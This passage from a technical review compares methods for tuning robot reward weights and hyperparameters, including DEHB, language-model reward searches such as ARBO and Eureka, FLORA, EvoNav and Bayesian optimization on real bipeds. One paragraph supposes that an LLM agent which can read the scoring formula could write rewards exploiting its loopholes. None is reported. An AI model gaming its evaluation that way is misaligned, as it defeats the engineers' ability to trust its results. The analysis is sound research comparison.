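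The optimizer was DEHB, the evolutionary version of Hyperband, which makes new candidates by adding the difference between two earlier ones to a third. Its short runs lasted a ninth or a third of the full length. Each search had a budget equal to 133 full training runs for PPO or 80 for SAC. Each candidate was trained with three seeds, and each winner with ten new ones. Each search ran five times, so every result comes from 50 new training runs.

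The table gives median results for the two harder tasks, measured as distance for the humanoid and dirt removed (maximum 142) for wiping. The percentages are the standard deviation across episodes relative to the mean.

| Search | Humanoid, PPO | Humanoid, SAC | Wipe, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default settings) | 4,196 (<1%) | 3,273 (11%) | 101 (24%) |
| Weights only | 4,464 (<1%) | 5,284 (11%) | 108 (24%) |
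| Hyperparameters only | 4,826 (1%) | 4,881 (18%) | 132 (10%) |
| Hyperparameters by DEHB, weights at random | 5,112 (2%) | 5,913 (17%) | 134 (10%) |
| Both by DEHB | 5,433 (7%) | 6,033 (12%) | 136 (8%) |
| Both by DEHB, with variance penalty | 5,485 (1%) | 6,103 (1%) | 130 (10%) |

Searching the reward weights and hyperparameters together gave the best median in all three columns, despite the larger search space. On the SAC humanoid, the joint search beat the better of the two separate searches by 14%. On the wiping task, it gained only 3% over tuning the hyperparameters alone. On the two easier tasks, the lander and the ant, it mostly matched the better separate search, except that tuning only the hyperparameters did slightly better for the ant trained with PPO.

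These results differ from those of Faust and colleagues on whether to tune the weights or the hyperparameters first. Without the variance penalty, tuning only the hyperparameters beat tuning only the weights in five of seven comparisons, all except SAC on the lander and SAC on the humanoid. In the 2019 study, tuning the weights won six of eight. The difference may arise because the 2019 hyperparameter searches had more settings to cover, or because the two studies used different simulators and default settings. In both studies, weights mattered more than hyperparameters for SAC on the humanoid, though by 489% in one and 8% in the other.

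#### Why the two interact

Dierkes and colleagues trained PPO on the lander over a dense grid to see how reward weights and hyperparameters depend on each other. For each pair of one weight and one hyperparameter, they tried every combination of 100 values of each with ten seeds, or 100,000 training runs per pair. A grid this dense is feasible only for a very small task.

The best weight for distance to the landing pad changed a lot with the discount factor and with a PPO setting called generalized advantage estimation, which controls how far ahead the algorithm looks when it evaluates an action. The best weights depended very little on the learning rate. The best weight for tilting stayed near zero whatever the hyperparameters, so the lander probably doesn't need that term. In some places the boundary between successful and failed training was sharp. The region of good distance weights was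 not convex, so a search that moved straight from one good setting to another could pass through failures.

The discount factor γ changes the meaning of a set of reward weights, so weights tuned at one discount factor are tuned only for that one. Suppose a robot earns 1 unit of reward per step. If a fall ends the episode, the robot loses all future reward, worth about 1/(1 − γ). That is 33 units at γ = 0.97 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Raising γ from 0.97 to 0.99 therefore roughly triples the loss from a fall relative to the penalty for one jerky step, although the weights have not changed.

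The best weights for the humanoid were far from the defaults. The default reward weights distance at 1.25 and staying upright at 5. The best PPO configuration used 9.28 and 2.82, and the best SAC configuration used 7.61 and 2.99. Both raised the ratio of distance to staying upright at least tenfold. This is unsurprising because the outer score was distance, and a score that penalized falls might have favored different weights. The best weights for the joint-force penalty were 0.94 and 0.92, close to the search limit of 1, so a wider range might have given better results.

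#### The size of the reward

For SAC on the ant and the humanoid, Dierkes and colleagues searched the overall scale of the reward as a separate number alongside the weights. To keep the weights from also changing the scale, they rescaled each candidate's weights w so that their absolute values had the same sum as those of the default weights ŵ, using w′ = w × ‖ŵ‖₁/‖w‖₁.

The experiments compared tuning a separate reward scale with fixing the scale at 1 and widening the weights' ranges to cover the same values. The separate scale scored 8,199 against 7,625 on the ant, a clear difference, and 6,033 against 5,846 on the humanoid, which is within noise. A separate scale is therefore a sensible default with SAC, though two tasks are limited evidence.

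#### Random weights did surprisingly well

The fourth row of the table is a control that shows how much of the gain depended on DEHB choosing the weights. DEHB chose the hyperparameters, but the weights were drawn at random. For SAC on the humanoid, random weights scored 5,913 and weights chosen by DEHB scored 6,033, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.99). About 90% of the improvement over tuning the hyperparameters alone came from trying different weights and keeping the best. For PPO on the humanoid, random weights achieved about half of the improvement. They also achieved half on the wiping task, but the whole improvement there was only 4 points.

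Random search has a good chance of finding good weights when there are only three. If 5% of the search space gives good results, 80 random candidates have a 98% chance (1 − 0.95⁸⁰) of including at least one from that region. With 15 weights, the good region may be a much smaller share of the space, so these results are weak evidence of how random search would do on a full walking reward. Random-search controls are still useful, because a study that compares its optimizer only with default weights could credit the optimizer with a gain that random search would also have found.

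#### The variance penalty

A second set of searches used the variance-penalized version of the score, which favors consistent policies. With SAC on the humanoid, the joint search found policies whose distance varied by 1% between episodes instead of 12%, and the median distance rose from 6,033 to 6,103. With PPO, the variation dropped from 7% to 1%. A fall ends an episode early and shortens the distance, so the steadier policies probably fell less often.

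The penalty worked best when the search covered both the reward weights and the hyperparameters. With SAC on the humanoid, it cut the variation only from 11% to 8% when the search covered the weights alone, and from 18% to 15% when it covered the hyperparameters alone. On the wiping task, the variation rose from 8% to 10% with the penalty.

#### A default reward that ranks policies wrongly

Dierkes and colleagues also scored their policies with each task's default reward. On the wiping task, this reward did not rank the policies by how much dirt they removed. The jointly tuned policies removed more dirt than those with only tuned hyperparameters (136 against 132) but earned less default reward (127 against 134). Policies from the weights-only search removed slightly more dirt than the untuned ones (108 against 101) but earned much less default reward (77 against 108).

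The default reward gives the arm points for touching the table, so a policy that leaves some dirt and keeps its sponge on the table until the episode ends can score higher than one that finishes cleaning quickly. An engineer who compared policies by this reward would have concluded that tuning the weights had made the robot worse.

#### What the search costs

| Task | One PPO search | One SAC search |
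|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 4 hours | 60 hours |
| Ant | 12 hours | 15 hours |
| Humanoid | 36 hours | 60 hours |
| Wipe | not run | 120 hours |

The ant and humanoid searches used about six GPUs in parallel, so the 60-hour humanoid search took about 360 GPU-hours, and the five repeats for one entry in the results table took about 1,800. The joint search had the same budget as each separate search. With SAC, it usually matched the better separate search after a third of the budget and kept improving.

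The search would take longer for an engineer with a real quadruped. Li and colleagues measured 72 minutes per candidate for ANYmal-D. At that rate, 80 full runs take four days one after another, or 12 days if the 80 runs don't already include the three seeds per candidate.

The experiment also leaves out much of what makes walking rewards hard to tune. It uses only simulated robots, its two walking tasks have three weights each, and its outer scores don't measure energy, smoothness or wear. The search could behave differently with fifteen weights and a real robot whose motors can overheat.

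### Is Bayesian optimization the best way to choose the weights?

| Study | Optimizer | Weights searched | Candidates or agents | Seeds per candidate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | CMA-ES (evolutionary) | 4 or 6, plus distances | 1,000 | 1 | Hand-tuned weights, classical planners |
| Faust and colleagues | Gaussian process (Bayesian) | 3 or 4 | up to 1,000 | 1 | Default settings, hyperparameter search |
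| Kim, Kim and Park | Grid | 2 | 16 or 28 | 1 | Nothing |
| Petrenko and colleagues | Population-based (evolutionary) | 5, plus PPO settings | 8 to 32 | 1 | Best of 8 PPO runs |
| Liang and colleagues | Learned meta-policy | Many, reset during training | 1 run at a time | not applicable | Fixed heuristic weights |
| Dierkes and colleagues | DEHB (evolutionary) | 3 to 7, plus hyperparameters | 80 or 133 full runs | 3, then 10 new | Default settings, random weights, separate searches |

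Only the 2019 AutoRL study, by Faust and colleagues, used Bayesian optimization. Its comparison can't show that a Gaussian process is good at choosing reward weights, because it changed what the search tuned and kept the search method fixed. Dierkes and colleagues compared DEHB with random draws for choosing the weights, but neither method is Bayesian. None of the six studies ran a Gaussian process and an evolutionary method on the same reward with the same budget.

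Some of the evidence for DEHB comes from tuning reinforcement-learning hyperparameters, where it had beaten other optimizers. Dierkes and colleagues chose it for that reason, but those results do not show how well it tunes reward weights.

Petrenko and colleagues describe earlier work that combined Bayesian and evolutionary methods. It used Bayesian optimization, limited to a region around the current best, to choose new settings during population-based training. It tuned hyperparameters and network designs on standard simulated bodies, but not reward weights.

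A direct test would be feasible on a small task, using one reward with at least ten terms, one outer score fixed in advance, and equal budgets for a Gaussian process, a tree-structured Parzen estimator, DEHB and random draws. Each search would need several repeats, as in the experiments by Dierkes and colleagues, because two optimizers can differ less than two runs of the same one. On the SAC humanoid, for example, random weights could easily have scored higher in a single pair of searches.

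## Simulation experiments with language models as the searcher

A black-box search gets one score from each training run and can change only the numbers the engineer included in the search. Each run also produces a log with a curve for every reward term, and an error message if it crashes. If the tracking term sits near its maximum from the first iteration, it probably gives too much credit to a robot that stands still. Changing the term's weight would scale it but not change its shape. A language model can read the log, rewrite the term in code and propose the whole reward function, including its terms and weights, as the next candidate.

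An engineer who replaces the Gaussian process with a language model gives up calibrated uncertainty. If a Gaussian process suits the problem, about 95% of new scores fall within two standard deviations of its predictions. With few scores the standard deviation can be wrong, but each new score helps check it. A language model might write that it is 80% sure the orientation penalty is too strong, but nothing in the search ensures that about 80% of such guesses are right.

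### A full record, a fixed schedule and a separate scorer

Li and colleagues built ARBO (Agentic Reward Black-box Optimization). They ruled out a surrogate model, arguing that fitting one would take many full training runs in advance. That reason is weak, since Bayesian optimization usually starts with a handful of runs and refits after each new one. A better reason is that an ordinary Gaussian process requires every candidate to be a point in the same space, and two reward programs with different terms don't share a set of coordinates.

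ARBO copies one feature of Bayesian optimization by letting every past result influence the next choice. Earlier language-model searches passed only a few past candidates to the model. Li and colleagues logged a tree search of this type on seven robot-hand tasks and found that 77% of its 684 candidates neither improved on the best score nor appeared in any later prompt.

ARBO's record has two parts. The first holds the observations: each candidate's code, its outer score, the training curve of every term, and the error message if it crashed. The second belongs to the *agent*, a language model that works through tools such as shell commands. It consists of a short file of diagnoses and plans, which the agent overwrites every round, and a version history that shows which candidate was derived from which. Li and colleagues compare this second part to the posterior in Bayesian optimization, although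 it contains no probabilities.

In each round, the agent reads whatever it chooses from the record, writes one or more reward functions and submits them together. A separate scoring program trains a policy on each function under fixed settings and adds the results to the observations.

Because the agent's notes give no reliable measure of uncertainty, Li and colleagues did not let it decide when to explore. A fixed schedule does that:

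- For the first five rounds, the agent must write structurally new rewards.
- After that, it must refine the best reward so far.
- If 20 refining rounds in a row bring no improvement, it must go back to new structures for up to five rounds.

With 72 candidates, the third rule may never apply. It takes effect in round 26 at the earliest, and a search that submits three candidates per round ends after round 24. The agent chooses its batch size, so this varies by run, but some of the walking searches may have explored only at the start.

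The agent can't start the scoring program, edit it or change a past score, which rules out the crudest ways to cheat. But it can read the scoring code, and its instructions tell it to study the exact formula without imitating it mechanically. An ordinary black-box search finds a loophole in its outer score only by chance. An agent that reads the formula could notice that the fall penalty is almost zero at low commanded speeds and write a reward that exploits this. Li and colleagues report no such case, but a searcher that knows the formula is more likely to exploit flaws in an outer score than one that receives only numbers.

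### Six searches with equal budgets

Li and colleagues compared ARBO with five other searches in which a language model writes reward code. Eureka asks the model to improve the best candidate of the previous batch. REvolve and ShinkaEvolve keep a population and build on high scorers, RF-Agent expands a search tree, and R\* alternates between changing the code and adjusting its numbers. All six used the same language model and were allowed the same number of candidates, which was 128 on ten tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands.

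| Search | Earlier candidates that shape the next one | Average success, ten hand tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ARBO | Any in the full record, chosen by the agent | 91.8% |
| Eureka | The best of the previous batch | 79.2% |
| ShinkaEvolve | At most three, mostly high scorers | 74.1% |
| RF-Agent | At most four from the search tree | 70.7% |
| REvolve | One or two from an archive of up to 13 | 65.5% |
| R\* | The best so far, or two drawn by rank | 64.0% |

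Li and colleagues report that ARBO gained 29.9% over the average of the other five searches and 16% over Eureka alone. Eureka has the simplest rule of the five but beat the other four. ARBO came first on seven of the ten tasks, though it led by half a percentage point or less on two of them. Its largest lead was on a grasp-and-place task, where it reached 98.4% and the next best search reached 52.7%.

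The walking experiments used ANYmal-D and the two-legged robot Cassie, each on flat and rough ground. Each search had 72 candidates per task, and each candidate trained for 800 PPO iterations.

| Task | Mean time per candidate | Middle 80% of candidates | 72 candidates in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal-D, flat | 72 min | 48–96 min | 86 hours |
| ANYmal-D, rough | 114 min | 87–139 min | 137 hours |
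| Cassie, flat | 67 min | 37–106 min | 80 hours |
| Cassie, rough | 76 min | 57–97 min | 91 hours |

One method's searches on all four tasks add up to about 395 hours, or a little over four days if the workstation's four GPUs each train one candidate at a time. ARBO led from early in these searches, but the other methods had achieved most of the same gain by the end of the budget. Its advantage was much larger on a power-grid task, where the policy gets little feedback before a blackout. On traffic signals, where delays are visible at every step, it did slightly worse than the average of the other methods. Walking rewards also give feedback at every step, which may be why the choice of search method mattered less there. The difference between methods matters more to an engineer with a budget of 20 runs than to one with 72.

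The published success rates are scores from the search itself, which used a single seed. All six methods had the same number of chances to benefit from a lucky seed, so their ranking is more trustworthy than the rates themselves. Retraining the winners on five new seeds tests how well one particular reward performs across seeds, but not how reliably a method finds a good reward. The language model's output is also random, and a second search from the same starting point would propose different rewards. The results appear to come from one search per method and task, so a small gap between two methods could be due to chance.

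A text-only record can also miss unnatural movement, because training curves cover only what the reward terms measure. No term measured the twisted waist of Bora's humanoid, so an agent would have had no curve showing it.

None of the six searches used a Gaussian process. R\* has a stage for tuning parameters, but it relies on language models' judgments. A Gaussian process could have tuned the weights of Isaac Lab's default reward terms for walking robots with the same 72 runs. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of ARBO's gain on the walking tasks came from new reward terms and how much from better parameter values.

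### Repairing the terms, then tuning the weights

The two kinds of work are easier to distinguish in Khandelwal and Gupta's quadruped study because they happened at different times. The agent was Claude, Anthropic's language model, working through a coding tool with access to files, logs and four GPUs. A person set broad goals, such as consulting an open-source walking project, and the agent ran fourteen waves of experiments on a simulated 12-joint robot on rough ground.

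Most of the progress in the first eight waves came from changes that a search over weights could not have made. Training runs kept freezing partway, even after the agent tried fewer simulated robots, other starting positions and larger physics buffers. Runs began to finish after it replaced the terrain, which included boxes and stair-like shapes, with smoother ground. The agent then copied four reward terms from the open-source project, including one for a diagonal gait and one that penalizes differences in air time between the feet. Its first weights for the new setup were too harsh, and the robots collapsed. Milder weights reduced the velocity error to 0.29 by wave 8.

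The later waves mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. The best error went from 0.29 to 0.27, 0.271, 0.266 and, in wave 12, 0.263. Khandelwal and Gupta call each step a genuine improvement, but the second step slightly raised the error, and the last two changes are small compared with the change a different seed might cause. Wave 13 included the run whose total reward rose while its tracking got worse, and no run in the last two waves beat 0.263.

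Khandelwal and Gupta conclude that these waves searched the space thoroughly. They report testing seven gait weights, four levels of the posture penalties, three pairs of tracking weights, six air-time weights and two contact penalties. Those values make 1,008 combinations, but the last six waves contained only about thirty runs. The agent mostly changed one weight at a time and then combined the best values, which can miss two changes that help only when made together. A Gaussian process would have used all thirty or so scores at once and could have proposed new combinations.

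Reading the logs was useful even in this phase. Runs were still freezing in some later waves, and a frozen run returns no score. The search should rerun the same weights if the physics engine caused the freeze, but avoid that region if the weights made the simulation unstable. A standard optimizer receives the same missing score in both cases, so an engineer would have to write a rule to distinguish them.

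A second experiment tests whether changing only the weights can fix a poor reward. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rewards for a car in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The search used no numerical outer score. Instead, in each round, a model that can interpret video compared the trained drivers in pairs and picked the best one, and a person wrote comments for the next round. The team ran the whole search ten times. All 200 rewards they analyzed had terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track, yet only three of the ten final drivers placed better than GT Sophy, a champion-level driver whose reward experts had refined by hand.

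Because the terms were similar, the weights might explain the uneven results. Ma and colleagues used the reward from their best search as a reference and picked two searches that had ended badly. They kept each search's terms and used gradient descent to find the weights that made its reward correlate as closely as possible with the reference on recorded laps. They then rescaled the rewards and trained new drivers on three seeds. Both reweighted rewards matched the reference almost perfectly on the recorded laps. The new drivers did better in the first case. In the second, they finished in better places but collided more often, and they did not match the drivers trained on the reference reward.

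A reward can correlate highly with the reference and still miss rare but important events. If collisions account for 1% of the variance in the reference reward and are unrelated to the rest, a reward that ignores only collisions still correlates with the reference at √0.99, or about 0.995. The recorded laps also came from a different driver, and a newly trained driver gets into situations that those laps don't contain. Both explanations are inferences, but either could account for the second case.

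This does not test Bayesian optimization, because Ma and colleagues fitted the weights to a reward they already knew to be good, which an engineer starting a project doesn't have. A search that trained a driver for each set of weights, with a limit on collision time, might have repaired the second reward too, but it would have needed far more computation. A full training run took about ten days on one GPU and a dozen game consoles.

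### Scoring rewards without full training

Fitting weights to recorded laps needs no new training runs, and two hybrid systems from 2026 reduce training in similar ways. The first, FLORA, combines a language model with Bayesian optimization to learn a reward for robot arms from five demonstrations of a task, such as opening a box (Xu, Sun and colleagues, *Beyond Pixels*, 2026). GPT-4.1 writes a program φ that estimates task progress from the movement of points on the gripper and the objects. Bayesian optimization, with upper confidence bound as the acquisition function, then tunes the numbers in the program, such as thresholds and weighting factors, starting from the values GPT-4.1 suggested.

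The optimizer tries to maximize a score computed from the demonstrations alone:

J = Σ (λ₁C_stage + λ₂C_prog + λ₃C_pbrs), summed over the demonstrations.

- C_stage is the share of time steps at which the program identifies the current stage of the task correctly.
- C_prog is the rank correlation between φ and time, which is 1 if the estimated progress always rises.
- C_pbrs is the share of steps at which γφ(next state) − φ(current state) is zero or more.

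The optimizer fits the numbers on three of the demonstrations, and the other two test whether the program generalizes. The language model then revises the structure of the best programs. This takes one to eight hours per task, about as long as training one to seven of Li and colleagues' candidates for ANYmal-D on flat ground.

Xu and colleagues also ran each half of the system alone, five times per variant. On a peg-insertion task, the full system scored J = 8.95, Bayesian optimization alone scored 8.74, and the language model's revisions alone scored 7.69. Most of the benefit on this task came from tuning the numerical parameters. However, the optimizer still needed a program to work on, and the comparison favors the optimizer because J is the quantity it was maximizing.

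FLORA's numbers also differ from the weights in a walking reward, which help determine which gait is best. FLORA's training reward adds γφ(next state) − φ(current state), plus a similar term for milestones, to a simple success signal. Shaping of this form provably leaves the best policy unchanged, so in theory the numbers affect how fast the robot learns but not which behavior is best. Fitting them well is therefore only indirect evidence that Bayesian optimization would choose good weights for walking.

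FLORA's score has a serious weakness because all five demonstrations it uses are successes. Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network trained for the same objective. On new successful attempts, the network's estimate correlated slightly better with time than the program's (0.99 against 0.97). But on a mixture of successes, near misses and random movements, its ranking agreed less with the true order (0.60 against 0.80). In another test, with five noisy demonstrations and the objects in new positions, the correlation with time was 1.00, but agreement with the true order was 0.13, compared with 0.92 for clean demonstrations.

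The score also assumes that progress never reverses. If a peg jams, the robot has to pull it back before trying again, and the reward penalizes this movement. The score doesn't include force or energy use. Even so, on a physical arm, policies trained with FLORA's reward succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts at peg insertion and box opening after 20 minutes of training, while the closest competitor succeeded in 5 and 8. These trials tested finished rewards and weren't used to choose the numbers.

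The second hybrid uses cheap checks to decide which candidates deserve full training. In *EvoNav*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) searched for a reward that steers a simulated robot through a crowd of up to 20 people. A language model maintains eight candidates, which pass through three stages:

1. For ten generations, no policy trains at all. The system takes 100 recorded scenes with ten possible paths each and ranks the paths by a fixed rule that considers success first, then progress, then collisions. A candidate scores well if its reward ranks the paths in the same order.
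2. For 16 rounds, each candidate trains a small policy for 8,000 steps, and the language model edits the reward after reading the results.
3. For three rounds, each candidate trains a full policy for 10 million steps.

If all eight candidates reach the last stage, the search needs 24 full training runs, compared with 232 if all 29 rounds used full training. The results below are for the harder setting, in which people vary in speed and size and may change their goals on the way.

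| Reward | Success | Collisions | Timeouts | Time spent intruding on people's paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 89.4% | 7.9% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 7.3% |
| CARD, another language-model search | 91.4% | 6.1% | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

EvoNav's robot reached its goal more often than the others and hit fewer people. But it spent almost twice as much time as the hand-made reward's robot in places where the system predicted people would walk, and almost three times as much in the easier setting (8.9% against 3.1%). The first stage ranks rewards by success, progress and collisions, so it doesn't penalize a reward that sends the robot across people's paths without hitting them. That can't be the whole explanation, because Eureka and CARD train policies in full and also had high intrusion. All three searches may have selected too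 weakly for keeping out of people's way.

The stages that use less compute also have to rank candidates roughly as full training would. Zhao and colleagues support this by showing that scores in the second and third stages have nearly the same distribution, but the distributions would also match if the small policies ranked the eight candidates in reverse order. Rank correlation between stages is the relevant measure, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as part of their method. Another test is to remove the last stage, which gave 92.9% success, within noise of the full result. The full-training stage lowered collisions from 5.9% to 4.5% but raised timeouts from 1.4% to 2.3%, so it changed the balance between safety and speed more than the overall success rate.

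Before each round of training, the system in the Gran Turismo study discarded the half of the proposed rewards that agreed least with earlier preferences between drivers. Ma and colleagues found that this agreement reliably predicted the better driver only after about 100 preferences. Each of their searches collected at most 40, so the filter was probably little better than discarding rewards at random.

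### When the terms are already fixed

If the engineer trusts the five reward terms from the four-legged robot and only wants better weights, a language model's main advantage, writing new terms, no longer helps. Fixing the tracking weight at 1 leaves four weights to tune, and 72 runs are plenty for a Gaussian process. It accounts explicitly for noise in the scores, can estimate the chance that a candidate stays under a fall limit, and gives the engineer a basis for deciding when to stop. It also can't deliberately exploit a loophole in the scoring formula, although it may still find one.

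A Gaussian process takes almost no compute to run. On the hand tasks, ARBO's language model processed about 177,000 input tokens and generated 22,000 output tokens per candidate, or over 14 million tokens for a 72-candidate search. That may be small next to 86 hours of GPU time. A bigger concern is that the results depend on which language model is used. Of the five that Li and colleagues tried, two did poorly, particularly on manipulation.

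Plain Bayesian optimization discards most of the information from each run. If a robot falls because the smoothness penalty overwhelms the tracking term, the training curves may show this after one run, while the optimizer may need several more scores to avoid that region. The difference grows with the number of weights. With fifteen weights, 72 scores leave most of the space unexplored, while a language model trained on many published walking rewards can start from plausible values. An engineer can give a Gaussian process the same advantage by using a language model's suggestions as initial candidates, as FLORA does.

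The fixed reward terms may also be the wrong ones, and a search over their weights won't reveal that a term is missing. The search returns the best weights it finds, and the engineer has to watch the resulting robot walk to discover the problem.

None of these studies compared a language model with a Gaussian process on the same fixed reward terms, using trained policies and an independent outer score. On Li and colleagues' four walking tasks, the comparison would take about eight days on their workstation with four runs at a time. A Gaussian process that tuned the weights of the default terms would need 288 training runs, or about four days, and a language model restricted to changing the same weights would need another four days.

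## Tuning against the physical machine

A search scored only in simulation finds weights that suit the simulator. Scoring candidates on the robot addresses this directly, but roboticists have mostly done so for conventional controllers, which are quick to change. These controllers have adjustable numbers called *gains*, which set, for example, how hard the motors push back when the torso leans. An engineer can type in new gains and start the next hardware trial a minute later. New reward weights affect the robot only after a training run turns them into a new policy, and that run took Li and colleagues 72 minutes per candidate on ANYmal-D.

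Stenger and colleagues explain that tuning a controller takes few trials because its structure already deals with the robot's dynamics, so the search only has to find a few fixed numbers, usually fewer than ten. Tens of experiments may be enough, while deep reinforcement learning typically needs millions of interactions. However, the controller's structure limits how well the robot can perform.

### Cost weights that need no training run

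One kind of controller comes with weights that work almost exactly like reward weights. For a *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR), the engineer writes down a cost to minimize,

Σ_t ( x_tᵀ Q x_t + u_tᵀ R u_t ),

where x_t is how far the machine is from its target state, u_t is the motor command, and Q and R hold the weights. Given a linear model of the machine, a standard equation yields the gains that minimize this cost in a fraction of a second. This is the two-level problem from the start of the report, with an equation in place of the training run. The weights still need tuning because the model is only approximately right, so the gains that are best on paper may not be best on the machine.

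Marco-Valle (2020), in *Bayesian Optimization in Robot Learning*, used Bayesian optimization to choose these weights on a robot arm balancing an upright pole and on a humanoid doing squats. Each trial used the weights expected to give the most information about where the best ones lie. Both searches improved a controller that already worked, in what Marco-Valle calls "a handful of experiments". Starting from a working controller is easier than starting with a robot that cannot yet stand.

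Yeganegi, Khadiv and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Humanoid Locomotion Using Trajectory Optimization and Sample-Efficient Learning*, tuned the weights of a motion planner for a 41 kg humanoid. They worked entirely in simulation, with a full-body simulator playing the part of the robot. The planner uses a much simpler model to decide where the feet should land and how the body should move. Its cost has three weights:

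- α, on matching the commanded velocity
- β, on keeping the point where the ground pushes back near the middle of the foot
- γ, on needing little friction

With α = 1 and β and γ at zero, the simulated robot walked well at 1 m/s but fell when pushed sideways with 60 N for 0.2 seconds. Raising β to 70 kept it upright after the same push. It fell again on a slippery floor, where the friction coefficient was 0.15 but the planner assumed 0.4. Raising γ to 30 prevented this fall, but the robot then took shorter steps and followed the commanded speed less closely.

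The outer score was the squared velocity error over the walk, plus a penalty if the body ended too far from its normal height. Yeganegi and colleagues ran the search under several conditions, with and without pushes and slippery ground. These conditions matter as much as the formula, because the robot tracked well on dry, undisturbed ground with β and γ at zero, and scoring only there would have done little to favor higher values. In the two-weight search, they fixed α at 1 and started from β = γ = 1,000, the most cautious corner of the search range.

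### Walking within three trials

ATRIAS is a two-legged robot that weighs about 64 kg and walks on point feet around a boom. It cannot balance on one leg without moving, so many settings make it fall. *Using Simulation to Improve Sample-Efficiency of Bayesian Optimization for Bipedal Robots* (Rai, Antonova and colleagues, 2018) estimates that 10,000 trials on it would take seven days "in theory", which matches one-minute trials run nonstop. In practice, someone had to return the robot to its starting position after each trial, and parts often malfunctioned, especially after unstable gaits.

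Their controller decides where to put the next foot with the rule

x_p = k(v − v_tgt) + C·d + 0.5·v·T,

where v is the robot's speed, v_tgt is the target speed, d is the distance from the standing leg to the center of mass and T is the time the leg takes to swing. The first search tuned five numbers: k, C, T and two gains that keep the torso upright. The second tuned nine, adding the desired lean and the desired height with its gains.

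The outer score, where lower is better, was

- 100 minus the distance covered, if the robot fell
- the gap between actual and target speed, if it kept walking

A robot that falls after 3 m scores 97, and one that walks 0.2 m/s too slowly scores 0.2, where lower is better. Falling can therefore never improve the score, whereas it can under the fall penalty at low commanded speeds.

For the five-parameter controller, the robot had to speed up from 0.4 to 1.0 m/s, slow to 0.2 m/s and then step in place, for 50 steps in total. Rai and colleagues first tried 100 random settings on the robot, which walked with 10% of them, compared with about 27.5% in simulation. They also compared a standard Gaussian process with one that used simulation data. The standard version found a walking setting within 10 trials in three of five searches, and within 20 trials in four of five. The version that used simulation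 data found one within three trials in all five.

The 100 random trials provide a baseline for the standard search. If one setting in ten produces walking, random draws include a walking setting within 10 trials 65% of the time and within 20 trials 88% of the time. The standard search found one 60% and 80% of the time, which is no better than random, although five searches are too few to distinguish such similar rates. Early on, nearly every trial ends in a fall after a few meters and scores between about 90 and 100, which gives the surrogate model very little information. The version with simulation data succeeded within three trials in all five searches, which is unlikely to be luck because random draws would do the same with a probability of about 1 in 700.

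The nine-number controller was harder to tune. None of 100 random settings could follow the changing speeds. Rai and colleagues switched to a test of 30 steps at a constant 0.4 m/s, and 3 of another 100 random settings walked. The search with simulation data succeeded within five trials in all three attempts, while the standard search failed in all three with 10 trials each. Those three failures mean little, because random draws would also fail in all three about 40% of the time.

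### A kernel built from simulated walks

The simulation data enters through the kernel. The ordinary kernel compares two candidates' gains. Rai and colleagues replaced this with a comparison of how the candidates walk in simulation. They ran short simulations of 3.5 seconds for 20,000 settings of the five-number controller, and of 5 seconds for 100,000 settings of the nine-number one. For each simulated step, they awarded

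- 1 point if the swinging foot cleared the ground by enough
- 1 point if the body's height was about the same at the start and end of the step
- 1 point if the torso's lean was about the same
- the average speed in m/s

They added up the step scores and multiplied the total by the share of the allotted time that the robot stayed up. Suppose that with one setting the robot takes eight good steps at 0.4 m/s, earning 3.4 each, and stays up throughout, for a total of 8 × 3.4 = 27.2. With a second setting, it takes two poor steps, earning 1.3 each, and falls 30% of the way through, for a total of 2 × 1.3 × 0.3 = 0.78. A third setting has quite different gains, but the robot falls in much the same way, for a total of 0.9. With a length scale of 1, the kernel gives the second and third settings a correlation of 0.99 and gives neither any correlation with the first. If the real robot falls with the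 second setting, the model predicts that it will fall with the third too, so the search skips that setting.

Multiplying by time upright guards against controllers that collect many points before they fall. *Bayesian Optimization Using Domain Knowledge on the ATRIAS Biped* (Rai, Antonova et al., 2017) describes such controllers, which "chatter", taking steps of less than 0.1 seconds. A few don't fall in simulation and score well there, although they would very likely fall on hardware.

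Designing such a score takes expertise in walking, so the 2018 study also trained a neural network to predict four measurements of a simulated walk from the gains: how long the robot stays up, how far it gets, its average lean and its average speed. The kernel then compared these predictions. On the nine-parameter controller, this version found walking gains within six trials in all five searches, while the ordinary kernel found them within 10 trials in two of five. Before this comparison, Rai and colleagues reinstalled the robot's motion sensor, which had failed earlier, leaving them with less precise sensors on the boom. This changed the robot's behavior slightly, so they also reran the searches with the ordinary kernel.

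The kernel describes how a robot walks, not how good the walk is, so the same kernel works with different outer scores. Rai and colleagues showed this on a simulated two-legged model with 16 controller parameters. With a smooth score that improved steeply as the robot stayed up longer and got farther, the ordinary kernel needed 90 trials for 90% of searches to succeed. With a score that jumped between falling and walking, like the one on ATRIAS, it succeeded in only 1 of 50 searches after 100 trials. The two kernels built from simulation succeeded in over 90% of searches within 25 trials on the smooth score and in about 70% within 100 trials on the score with the jump. A large fixed penalty for falling therefore closes a loophole but makes the search harder.

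### Simulated and real trials in one model

Rodriguez, Brandenburger and Behnke (2018), in *Combining Simulations and Real-robot Experiments for Bayesian Optimization of Bipedal Gait Stabilization*, let the search itself decide whether each trial should take place in simulation or on the robot. They used an algorithm that Marco-Valle and colleagues had developed and demonstrated on a pole balanced on a moving cart. It models the real score as the simulated score plus an error,

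J_real(x) = J_sim(x) + ε(x),

and gives each part its own Gaussian process. A simulated trial informs only the first part, and a real trial informs the sum.

In their search over two gains, J_sim had a prior standard deviation of 2.48 and ε had one of 2.07, so the standard deviation of the real score before any trial was √(2.48² + 2.07²) = 3.23. Simulating a pair of gains until its simulated score is known exactly lowers this to 2.07. The remaining uncertainty comes from the simulator's error, which only real trials can reduce.

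The acquisition function divided the information expected from each trial by a penalty, 10 for a simulation and 50 for a real walk. The search chose a real walk only when it was expected to yield more than five times as much information as the best simulation, so it ran mostly simulations at first and used the robot once the simulations had ruled out most of the range.

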